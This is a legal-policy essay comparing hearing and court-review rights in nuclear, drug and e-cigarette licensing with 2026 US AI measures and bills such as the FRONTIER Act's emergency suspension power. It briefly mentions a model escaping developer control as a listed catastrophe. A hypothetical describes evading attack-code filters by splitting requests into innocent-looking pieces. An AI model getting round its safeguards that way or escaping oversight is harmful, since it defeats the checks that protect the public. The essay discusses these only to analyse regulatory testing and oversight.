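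The challenge to the storage licence failed both tests. Texas and Fasken disagreed with the NRC about what two statutes meant, a common kind of dispute, and the Supreme Court thought the two routes through intervention gave them an adequate chance of judicial review. Kavanaugh, quoting a 2009 D.C. Circuit decision, called a claim under this exception "essentially a Hail Mary pass". If the exception were any wider, almost anyone could avoid the Hobbs Act by describing a legal mistake as an abuse of power.

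The majority did not decide whether the licence was lawful. Kavanaugh said that history and precedent supported the NRC, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2025) notes that those remarks do not bind later courts and that the dissenters disagreed. An opponent who successfully intervenes in another storage case could therefore raise the question again.

### Gorsuch's dissent

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have let Texas and Fasken sue and would have ruled for them. He accepted, for the purposes of the case, that only a party to the licensing proceedings could go to court, but argued that both challengers were parties. He did not rely on the *Kyne* exception.

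Gorsuch saw no reason why someone who had taken part in one required stage of a licensing case should also have to be admitted to another to count as a party. Before the NRC could issue the licence, it had to complete a safety review and an environmental review, and offer a hearing. Texas and Fasken commented on the environmental review, which was open to public comment. The NRC answered them, and the final licence documents incorporated the results. Lower courts had long treated commenters as parties when an agency worked by notice and comment.

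He found support in section 189a, which provides for a hearing "in any proceeding" to grant a licence. He reasoned that a hearing within a proceeding is not the same thing as the proceeding, and that nothing in the section makes the hearing the only way to take part. He added that courts normally presume Congress wants judges to be able to review agency actions, and that they require a clear statement before they let an agency take cases away from them.

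That presumption led to Gorsuch's main objection, which was that the NRC controls who may challenge its decisions if only those it admits can sue over a licence. He compared this to "letting the fox guard the henhouse". Section 189a requires the NRC to admit any affected person who asks for a hearing. The NRC agreed that Fasken was such a person, but kept it out under contention rules that the agency had written itself.

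Kavanaugh answered that courts can review the NRC's decisions about whom to admit. Fasken could have challenged the contention rules in the D.C. Circuit but didn't. He also argued that section 189a makes an admitted person a party to the whole "proceeding", not just to the hearing, which suggests that Congress meant admission to be how a person becomes a party. This reading of the statute is more convincing than Gorsuch's, because it is hard to see why Congress would tell the NRC to admit people as parties if they could become parties by sending a letter.

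But Kavanaugh's answer only partly addresses the concern about gatekeeping. A court reviewing a rejected petition asks whether the objector met the NRC's admission requirements, not whether the licence was lawful. If the NRC correctly rejects every petition and then makes a serious legal mistake, the applicant may be the only one who can challenge the licence in court, and it will not want to.

Gorsuch suggested that someone should challenge the contention rules directly. The D.C. Circuit upheld them in 1990, but he noted that its decision does not bind the Supreme Court. The challengers in that case had argued that the stricter requirements were illegal only in combination with the rule on late contentions, not on their own. The D.C. Circuit had also deferred to the NRC's reading of the statute under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court has since overruled. Haemer thinks the issue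 may return as Congress and the president press the agency to work faster. The six justices in the majority did not rule on whether the contention rules are legal, though they cited the 1990 decision without signaling disapproval.

### Challenging the approval of a drug

A drug company that has received a final order can go straight to a federal court of appeals, as Vanda did over Hetlioz. Section 505 gives no such right to someone who thinks the FDA was wrong to approve a drug.

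A person who wants to challenge an FDA decision in court normally starts with a citizen petition, a written request anyone can file asking the agency to take, change or reverse an action. FDA regulations require this step before a lawsuit. The agency must respond within 180 days, but it can simply reply that it has not yet reached a decision. If the FDA eventually refuses the request, the petitioner can sue in federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a person aggrieved by an agency's action seek review.

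The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require someone who challenges an FDA decision in court to have been a party before the agency, as challengers to NRC licensing decisions must have been. But every plaintiff in federal court must meet the constitutional test for standing, which the Supreme Court applied to drug regulation in *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Four medical associations and several doctors who opposed abortion had sued over mifepristone, an abortion drug that the FDA approved in 2000. The agency relaxed its conditions for using the drug in 2016 and 2021, for example by dropping the requirement to collect it in person.

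Opponents filed a citizen petition against the original approval in 2002, and the FDA did not refuse it until March 2016. The plaintiffs sued in November 2022, more than six years later. Lawsuits against the government are generally subject to a six-year limit, and the Fifth Circuit held that the challenge to the original approval was too late (Bertrand, 2025). It let the plaintiffs continue their challenge to the later changes.

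The Supreme Court ended that challenge too, by a unanimous vote. A plaintiff must show that an injury has happened or is likely, that the government's action is the cause, and that a court could remedy it. These plaintiffs neither prescribed nor took mifepristone. The doctors among them said that the looser rules would send more women with complications to emergency rooms, where doctors might have to help complete an abortion against their consciences. The Court accepted that this would be an injury but found that federal law already lets doctors refuse to take part. The doctors also said they would lose time with other patients and might pay more for insurance. Kavanaugh, who wrote this opinion as well, thought the link between the rules and those harms was too speculative. He wrote that accepting it would also let a doctor sue over a higher speed limit because it led to more crash victims.

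The associations argued that they could sue because they had spent money studying the drug and petitioning against it. The Court answered that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing". Otherwise, any group could sue over any policy by spending a dollar to oppose it. The Court added that the associations would lack standing even if nobody else could sue, because some disputes should be settled through elections and Congress.

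Some outsiders can still sue. The Court listed people who may predictably be harmed when the government regulates someone else, such as a business's competitors, suppliers and customers, or the owner of the property next door. The maker of a rival drug therefore has a much better chance of challenging an approval than a medical association does. A patient could have standing if the drug was likely to injure them, but a patient who knows enough about a risk to sue over it can usually avoid it by not taking the drug. So the outsiders best placed to contest a lenient approval are often companies that want to protect their own sales.

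A reactor's neighbours would find the constitutional test easier to meet, since they can't opt out of the risk and the plant may lower the value of their homes. The Hobbs Act's requirement that they be a "party" is usually what stops them from suing over a licence.

### The retailers and the e-cigarette

Two days after deciding the nuclear case, the Supreme Court ruled in *Food and Drug Administration v. R. J. Reynolds Vapor Co* (2025) that shops could challenge the FDA's refusal to authorize a product they wanted to sell. A 2009 law requires companies to get the FDA's permission before selling a new tobacco product. The agency refused permission for the Vuse Alto, a popular e-cigarette that shops were already selling because the FDA had held off enforcing the law against such products.

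The manufacturer is based in North Carolina, so on its own it could have sued in the Fourth Circuit or the D.C. Circuit. Both courts had already ruled against other makers of flavoured e-cigarettes. The manufacturer instead filed in the Fifth Circuit with a Texas retailer and a Mississippi trade association. The FDA objected that only an applicant whose application had been denied could sue.

The Court disagreed, 7–2. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that Congress would have said "applicant" if it had meant only the applicant, and that "any person adversely affected" has long had a broad meaning in administrative law. The retailers lose profits when a product is refused, and they risk criminal penalties if they sell it anyway. She cited the nuclear ruling to distinguish a "party" from a "person".

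Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, objected that the retailers had no role in the FDA's review. The agency didn't have to notify them of the application or of the decision to refuse it, and much of the file was confidential. She also found it odd that when the FDA withdraws an approval, only the company that holds it may sue. By then a shop may have bought stock and display cases, while a shop waiting for a new product has usually spent nothing. Barrett replied that Congress had used different words for the two situations and the Court had to respect the difference.

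The retailers won on where the case could be heard, without a ruling on whether the refusal was wrong. Bloomberg Law's *Justices Side With E-Cigarette Makers in FDA Venue Dispute* reports that the Fifth Circuit was the only appeals court to have sided with manufacturers over such refusals, and that the justices had unanimously thrown out one of those rulings in April 2025.

The tobacco law's phrase "any person adversely affected" also covers fewer people than it seems to, because it applies to the refusal of a product, not to its approval. A shop that wants to sell an e-cigarette can use this clause, but a health charity that wants to keep it off the market would have to use the Administrative Procedure Act and explain how the approval had injured it.

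| | Nuclear licence (Hobbs Act) | Drug (section 505) | New tobacco product (2009 law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | A "party aggrieved" | "The applicant" | "Any person adversely affected" |
| Which decisions | Granting, refusing or changing a licence | Refusing or withdrawing approval | Refusing permission to sell |
| Steps beforehand | Apply for the licence or win admission as an intervenor | Obtain a final order and raise the objection with the FDA first | None for people other than the applicant |
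| Time limit | 60 days | 60 days | 30 days |
| Court | The federal court of appeals for the challenger's home area, or the D.C. Circuit | The same choice, based on where the applicant is | The same choice, based on where the challenger is |

### What a court can review and order

Judges reviewing a licensing decision mostly apply the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, under which they check whether the agency considered the relevant matters and gave reasons, not whether they would have decided the same way. They work from the agency's file and largely accept its findings of fact. They defer much less on questions of law now that the Supreme Court has overruled *Chevron*. A challenger may therefore do better by attacking an agency's legal authority, as Texas and Fasken did, than by attacking its forecasts of accidents.

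If the challenger wins, the court can cancel the decision, as the Fifth Circuit did with the storage licence, or send it back to the agency for a better explanation. Sometimes the court leaves a licence in force while the agency corrects a mistake. It does not normally issue a licence or approve a drug itself, so a company that wins an appeal against a refusal usually gets another decision from the same regulator or, like Vanda, a chance at a hearing.

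A lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend the decision. The challenger has to ask for a stay, and the court applies much the same test as the NRC does. Without a stay, a successful challenge can come too late to matter much. The D.C. Circuit rejected Fasken's appeal 16 months after the NRC issued the storage licence. If Fasken had won, it would have gained a hearing about a facility that already had permission to open.

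Courts can also act very quickly, and sometimes wrongly. In April 2023 a single district judge in Texas in effect ordered mifepristone off the market, more than 22 years after its approval. The Fifth Circuit put part of the order on hold and the Supreme Court then suspended all of it, so patients could still get the drug. Fourteen months later the Court held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. In the three statutes in the table, Congress avoided some of this risk by sending cases directly to a court of appeals, where three judges normally hear them.

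### How the gate to the hearing becomes the gate to the court

A neighbour might contend that a nuclear plant's application underestimates floods. If the licensing board rejects the contention because the supporting report is too thin, the neighbour can appeal to the Commission and then ask a court to review the rejection. The court will consider whether the report was good enough to justify a hearing. Even if the NRC's staff later misread the river data and approve the plant on that basis, the neighbour still can't challenge the licence. To raise that error, the neighbour would have to file a new contention on time, satisfy the rules on late filings, and go to court over the refusal if the board rejected that one too.

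The board accepted that the Palisades restart could affect the five groups opposing it, and that they therefore had standing, but it rejected their contentions. Unless the Commission or a court reverses that rejection, the Supreme Court decision prevents the groups from challenging the restart amendments under the Hobbs Act.

If nobody files a petition on an application, nobody can sue over the licence. The NRC can also narrow access to the courts by shortening the time for filing petitions or making late contentions harder to admit, because fewer people then become parties. Under *Vermont Yankee*, it can generally change such procedures without asking Congress, provided it respects section 189a.

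There are good reasons to tie the right to sue to participation in the agency's hearing. The agency hears an objection while it can still act on it, and the judges have a record to review. The company also knows who might sue and, 60 days after the licence is issued, whether they have. A developer about to borrow several billion dollars would reasonably value knowing this. Under Gorsuch's approach, anybody who had commented on the environmental statement and could show an injury might challenge the licence, including on grounds they had never raised with the NRC.

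Congress could keep most of these advantages with a less severe rule that let any injured person challenge the grant of a licence if they had raised the same objection in a written comment. The agency would still receive the objection first, but it could no longer prevent someone from suing by refusing them a hearing. The drawback would be more lawsuits, some about technical disputes that no board had examined.

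## What hearing rights exist in American AI policy

No American statute requires a licence to release an AI model, so nobody has the kind of hearing rights over a model that a reactor's neighbour or a drug company has in those licensing systems. But in the summer of 2026 the federal government made one developer withdraw models from the public and persuaded another to delay a full launch. Several bills in Congress would give officials explicit power to stop a model, and one of them, the FRONTIER Act, describes the developer's hearing in detail.

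### How the government influenced releases in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes what the administration did next. The Center is a left-leaning advocacy group critical of President Trump, but it quotes the main documents. On 2 June the president issued an executive order on AI that disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

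Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and a second Anthropic model, Fable. Export controls normally restrict foreigners' access, but in this case the American public lost access too. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a preview for a small group of partners. The company said it had shown officials what the model could do and was limiting the launch at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

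In early August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for frontier models, the last step the June order required, but did not publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details.

Neither company had much right to a hearing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on hearings and court review. A company can generally appeal within the Commerce Department and ask for an informal hearing, but the department doesn't have to hold one. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) objected that the controls on Fable gave the company no due process.

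OpenAI had even less to contest because it had agreed to a request, and a developer that does what officials ask never receives a formal refusal. When Nostrum sued over the FDA's complete response letter, the D.C. Circuit told the company to wait for a formal refusal.

### Voluntary, or a licence in practice?

The Center for American Progress accepts that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. It considers the framework "voluntary" in name only, because any developer considering ignoring a request knows what happened to Anthropic. The administration calls the framework voluntary, and the wording of the June order supports that description.

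GPT-5.6 went through a process much like approval regulation. Officials learned what the model could do, and OpenAI held back the general launch until they agreed to it. But this was a single launch, and the Center infers the threat from the timing rather than from anything OpenAI said. No licensing law barred OpenAI from releasing the model to everyone on 26 June.

The informal route is quick. OpenAI waited 12 days for clearance, far less than even an expedited NRC hearing is likely to take. The main fault of the informal route is that outsiders can't check the standard. The Center worries that officials could give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back one company while clearing a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It does not claim that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to know because the framework is unpublished. The Center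 also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It thinks Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

### What the FRONTIER Act would license

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill developed from a draft the two had released in June, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes.

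The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not require developers to get the government's permission to release a model. It would require them to publish a report on the model, including the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, no later than the release. Large developers would also have to register and provide information about their owners, offices and contacts, but the bill gives officials no power to refuse registration on safety grounds.

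The bill's licences are for private bodies that check developers' work, called independent verification organisations. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain one. The organisation would see unredacted records and report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh the risk of catastrophe.

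A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the organisations and could take advice from expert panels. To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the organisation is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for its assessments. An organisation could lose its licence for reasons that include outdated methods and a misleading plan. It could also lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to have poor safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it.

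The bill specifies no hearing for an organisation that loses its licence, though the Administrative Procedure Act would normally entitle the organisation to written notice and a chance to correct the problem first. A charity that thought an organisation was too close to the industry could comment when the Under Secretary wrote the licensing rules, but could not demand a hearing on that organisation's licence.

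### The developer's hearing

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also contribute to the catastrophe in one of several listed ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A verification organisation that finds such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

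The Secretary can start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination. He must normally warn the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too immediate for that, he can skip the warning but must explain why in writing. The order takes effect when he serves it.

The developer then has ten days to apply for an expedited hearing, and the Secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of receiving the application. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. It lapses 45 days later, on 15 April. If the developer applies on the last possible day, 11 March, the decision is due by 10 April, so the Secretary may have only five days to replace the provisional order with a final one. If the developer applies on 2 March, the decision is due by 1 April, two weeks before the provisional order lapses.

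These deadlines protect the developer if officials are slow. The Secretary can't issue a final order while an application is undecided, and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. Vanda had no such protection when the FDA overran its deadlines. But the department could miss a date by a few days and have to let a dangerous model back into use.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. This is more favourable to the company than reactor licensing and drug approval, where the applicant normally has the burden of proof. But the Secretary's burden may be light. The bill does not define "adequate evidence". In federal contracting rules, which require such evidence to suspend a contractor temporarily, the phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief that something happened. If a court adopted that meaning, the Secretary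 would not have to prove that the danger was more likely than not.

The developer can see all the information the Secretary relied on, along with any technical assessment. This is narrower than the FDA's rule, which also covers documents that hurt the agency's case. If a government engineer doubted the danger and the Secretary disregarded her memo, the developer might never see it. The bill also has no procedure for showing classified evidence to the developer's lawyers, though such evidence seems likely in a case about weapons.

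A bigger weakness is that the Secretary may appoint any hearing officer he likes and makes the final determination on his own order. Unlike the 2022 procedure for accelerated drug approvals, section 8 does not require a decision-maker who had no part in the original proposal. It also has no rules on witnesses or cross-examination, and under *Vermont Yankee* a court generally could not add them.

Only the provisional order carries a right to a hearing. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly if he makes a new written finding each time. The developer can ask him to lift an order, and he must answer within 14 days. He must lift it once the developer has met the order's conditions or the risk has passed, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

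### Going to court

A developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, unless the developer raised a constitutional claim. It could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 30 days of the judgment. The district court would have to set a schedule within ten days of the filing and apply arbitrary-and-capricious review. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

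If a provisional order lapses and no final order follows, the developer apparently never gets ordinary court review. The Secretary could therefore stop a model for up to 45 days on poor evidence, with a hearing in his own department as the only check. That is nearly four times as long as OpenAI waited over GPT-5.6. Supporters of the bill could reply that a judge should not have to decide overnight whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and that caution justifies a delay as short as six weeks.

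Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. That right might have helped Anthropic in June, although the government could have argued that it imposed the export controls for a different reason, such as foreign policy.

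### What outsiders could do

The section gives only the developer a right to take part in the hearing. A hospital that depends on a suspended model could not file evidence, and neither could a security researcher who thought the order too weak. State attorneys general also have no role in the hearing, although they can choose to receive incident reports and can sue developers that break the bill's reporting rules. An order also binds anyone who knows of it and works with the developer on the restricted activity. These people risk penalties of up to $10 million a day but can't apply for a hearing.

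Other parts of the U.S. House bill would give outsiders lesser opportunities. Anyone could comment on proposed rules or confidentially report a critical safety incident, though the Under Secretary would not have to review reports from anyone except developers. The public could read redacted audits and assessments, but only federal officials and participating state attorneys general could start a review of an excessive redaction.

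The bill does not specify who may sue over a final order. A business that lost access to a model might be able to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act if it could show an injury. Someone who wanted the Secretary to stop a model would have a much harder time, because the bill says the Secretary "may" issue an order but never requires one, and courts rarely review an agency's decision not to act. As with drugs, the hearing would protect only against mistaken restrictions.

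A state could not easily make up for this. As introduced, the bill bars states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including requirements to obtain certification or other approval before release. If the bill passed, a state licensing system with its own intervenors would probably be unlawful.

### Revisions and rival bills

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte. The revised bill would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Neither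 account mentions a change to the hearing in section 8. Trahan had not released the full text ten days after publishing the summary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

Also on 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises "due process" and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. It does not explain what hearing a developer would get, and Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

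Senators from both parties were close to introducing an AI safety bill in September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). The draft that Stan described included a power to block unsafe models. The value of that power to developers and the public would depend heavily on the procedure for using it.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order emergency action against a dangerous system in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A company that defied an emergency order could owe up to $20 million a day. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. If the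 FRONTIER Act also passed unchanged, the two would conflict, because section 8 of that act excludes every other federal route to stopping a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

Two earlier Senate bills came closer to a licensing system. Mitt Romney and colleagues introduced one of them, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, in December 2024. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. The bill lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended.

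The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act followed in September 2025. The bill appears to require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme but not to pass the tests, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that an advanced system would be kept off the market until it met the bill's safety criteria. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes the programme's purpose as giving Congress evidence for later regulation. The U.S. Senate text would require the department to send Congress a plan recommending, among other things, "certification procedures" and "licensing requirements". Congress would then still have to decide who could contest a refusal.

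Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. An independent judge would therefore review the case before the developer lost its model, rather than weeks later. A judge can act within hours in an emergency but may know little about AI. Anthropic also has an interest in making models harder to stop. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation on 30 November with independent safety tests and government authority to block models. The outline also includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

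Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework would require AI companies worth $1 billion or more to get a charter from Congress, and high-risk systems to get federal approval before release (*Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, Broadband Breakfast, 2026). Because Congress would grant charters by vote rather than adjudication, a company that failed to win one would have no hearing of the kind the NRC or FDA holds. Union and public-interest representatives would sit on each company's board, giving some outsiders influence inside the company instead of before a regulator.

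Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The table compares the government's 2026 practice with the proposals that specify a procedure in some detail.

| | What officials decide | Who may be heard | Who bears the burden | Who may appeal | What the public sees |
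|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls, as used in June 2026 | Whether a company needs permission to make a model available | The company, if the Commerce Department agrees | In practice, the company | The company, within the department; courts can hear constitutional claims | Usually little, since individual licensing matters are confidential |
| Voluntary review, as with GPT-5.6 | When to support a broad launch | The company, informally | No formal burden | Nobody, because there is no order | Whatever the company or officials disclose |
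| FRONTIER Act: verification licences | Whether an organisation may assess the largest developers | The applicant, in its application; expert panels may advise | The applicant | Not specified, so general law applies | Redacted versions of the organisation's later assessments |
| FRONTIER Act: section 8 | Whether to suspend or restrict a model | The developer | The Secretary, who must show "adequate evidence" | The developer, after a final order; the bill does not expressly exclude others | Final orders, renewals and rescissions, with redactions |
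| Anthropic's draft | Whether to ask a judge to halt a model | The department and, presumably, the developer, in court | Presumably the department | Presumably the losing side | Court records, unless the judge seals them |

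## How a licensing hearing for an AI model could work

The FRONTIER Act would give a hearing to a developer whose model officials want to stop, but it would not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model. A hearing on whether a model may go on sale makes sense only where that permission is required, a system called approval regulation. Academics and advocates disagree about whether approval regulation would suit AI, and if some of their arguments are right, there are limits to what a hearing could usefully decide.

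### The debate over approval regulation

Carpenter and Ezell worked out which features of the drug industry make FDA approval possible and asked whether frontier AI shares them. A drug's molecule stays the same after release, but a developer can retrain part of a model, and its customers can connect the model to new tools. Either change may make the model more dangerous, so the regulator would have to decide which changes create a new product. The regulator would also find it harder to combine reports of harm, because thousands of patients' experiences are informative only if they all took the same drug.

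Uncertainty about the harm is a deeper problem. People may be able to name a harm from AI but not put a probability on it, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. There may also be harms that nobody has named. Carpenter and Ezell compare safety tests for models with the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A licensing board could decide whether a developer had run a known test properly, but it could not weigh evidence about a danger that nobody had thought of. An outsider might be the first to think of such a danger.

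An unsuccessful drug usually goes unused, but a thief could copy an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, before any regulator had ruled on the model. A strict American licence would also achieve little if a developer in another country could release a similar model.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. They note that in 1906 Congress let the government act only against drugs already on sale, and that the power to block a drug before sale came decades later, as the science of testing improved. AI regulators might similarly learn what to test for through lighter rules, such as a duty to report incidents. They admit that this could go badly if the worst harm comes while the regulator is still learning.

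The AI Now Institute draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same lack of evidence. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency made companies produce evidence before selling them. On this view, a regulator shouldn't wait for good evidence about AI, because developers have little reason to produce it until somebody demands it. I find this convincing for questions a developer could answer by testing, such as whether its filters block requests for attack code, but less so for harms that nobody has identified. The Institute accepts that such harms may be an intractable problem for general-purpose models, and suggests that financial regulators, who deal with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide to handling them.

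Any licensing law would also have to survive a court challenge. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that courts would probably uphold one, but advises Congress to assume that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers AI. A law that makes people get permission before they speak is a "prior restraint". To be valid, such a licensing scheme needs clear standards, prompt decisions and access to a court, and the government must justify each refusal.

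The last requirement conflicts with both older systems, where the applicant has to prove its case. If a court treated the release of a model as speech, Congress might not be able to copy the burden of proof from section 505. Congress might not need these safeguards at all if judges decided that the safety tests were unrelated to what the model expressed. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether a model's output is protected speech.

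Mark and Scher also consider when the Constitution would entitle a developer to a hearing. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether the driver was likely to be liable. A regulator would probably also have to hear the developer before revoking a model's licence, except in an emergency. Courts have long let officials seize diseased food, for example, and hold the hearing later. A developer that has not yet built its model has a much weaker claim, so Mark and Scher want the law to specify the stage at which the right begins.

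### The danger of political retaliation

Some opponents of licensing worry more about who would run the tests than about the tests themselves. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) warns that an agency with a veto would probably use it to punish companies that are out of political favour. He thinks the temptation is especially strong with AI because people use it to express opinions. The James Madison Institute, another think tank, fears that officials could extract concessions from a developer that can't earn anything from a model until they approve it.

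These objections would be stronger if the alternative were a government that left models alone. Londoño himself thinks the informal controls of 2026 were in some ways worse than an FDA for AI. He says that officials relied on verbal evidence when they restricted Anthropic's models, and that the company had to negotiate in private to get the restrictions lifted. He still opposes a formal process, but concedes that it would offer due process, some predictability, published reasons and a chance to appeal.

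A hearing can make it harder for an official to punish a company over a grudge, because the official has to give a reason and support it with evidence. This protection depends on the presiding judge not answering to the same official, and the FRONTIER Act does not require that independence.

### A hypothetical application

Suppose Congress has passed a licensing law, and on 1 March a developer applies to release a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The model has filters meant to block requests for attack code. A university's computer security group thinks the developer tested the filters badly, because its testers asked for attack code directly but never tried splitting the job into small requests that each looked innocent. The procedures in this example come from the NRC and the FDA.

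Under NRC-style rules, the group must become an intervenor, but it cannot base its standing on living near a plant. It could say that hackers often attack the university's network, but almost every organisation in the country could say the same, so a board might find the injury too general. The group's expertise would not help it establish standing. If the board granted it standing, it would have perhaps 60 days to file a contention. It could argue that the developer never tested split requests, which would be a good contention provided that the rules require realistic tests and the public application describes what the testers did. If the developer's test report is confidential, the group may never learn that any tests were left out.

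A board might admit the contention in July. The developer would then have to start disclosing its test records within about a month, some of them under a protective order. Experts for both sides would submit written testimony. The NRC expects its quickest hearings to take less than six months and most others about 11 to 13.5 months, so a decision might not come until the following spring. If the group lost, it could appeal to the head of the agency and then to a court. If the board had refused to admit the group to the hearing, the group could appeal only that refusal.

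Because this is a contention of omission, the developer could end the dispute much sooner by running the missing test. The group would then have improved the safety review without winning a ruling.

In an FDA-style system, if the regulator's staff are satisfied with the tests, they approve the model without a hearing, and the group can only file a petition against a product already on sale. If the staff share the group's doubts, they write to the developer, which will probably run the extra test. A developer would have reason to demand a hearing only if it refused to run the test.

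The group could join that hearing on the regulator's side. It could submit evidence about split requests, but it would not be a party and normally could not question the developer's engineers. The developer would receive the relevant documents in the regulator's files, while the group would probably see only the public versions. By statute, the hearing should begin within about 300 days of the application. Vanda waited more than three and a half years after its request for the FDA to grant a hearing, which suggests that the process could take far longer. Only the developer could appeal a refusal.

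An advisory committee would be quicker. The regulator would choose about a dozen outside experts. If the committee already existed, the regulator could presumably arrange a one-day meeting within a month or two. One of the university's researchers might sit on the panel. Otherwise, the group could read the briefing papers, with the confidential parts removed, and speak for a few minutes. The group would have no right to appeal, and the regulator could ignore the committee's vote.

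The committee's usefulness would depend on what the regulator asked it. The group's point could decide the vote if the question was whether the developer had tested its filters against realistic attacks. But if the regulator asked whether the filters blocked direct requests for attack code, the experts could truthfully say yes and miss the problem. Of these procedures, only the NRC-style hearing would let the group choose the question and make the developer answer it.

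### Hearing times and the pace of AI

A hearing that lasts until the following spring looks far too slow for this industry. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into an index of models' capabilities. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Another model overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the leader changed 17 times and the median time in the lead was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

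A six-month hearing would last nearly four times as long as that median stay. Eighteen months, the NRC's limit for deciding a new reactor application, would be about eleven times as long. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) makes a similar comparison with aviation, noting that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft.

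But a hearing delays a release only if the release has to wait for it. Suppose the developer in the hypothetical case needs five months for safety tests and has to publish its test plan when they begin. The security group could object to the plan in the first month, and a board could rule by the end of the third. The developer would still have two months to test split requests, so the hearing would not delay the release.

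Holding the hearing during testing would let parties raise disputes about method early, but disputes about results would still have to wait until the end. The developer would also have to announce a new model months ahead, giving its rivals useful information. If a developer normally finishes its tests in three weeks, a hearing would not fit in that time unless the law required testing to start earlier.

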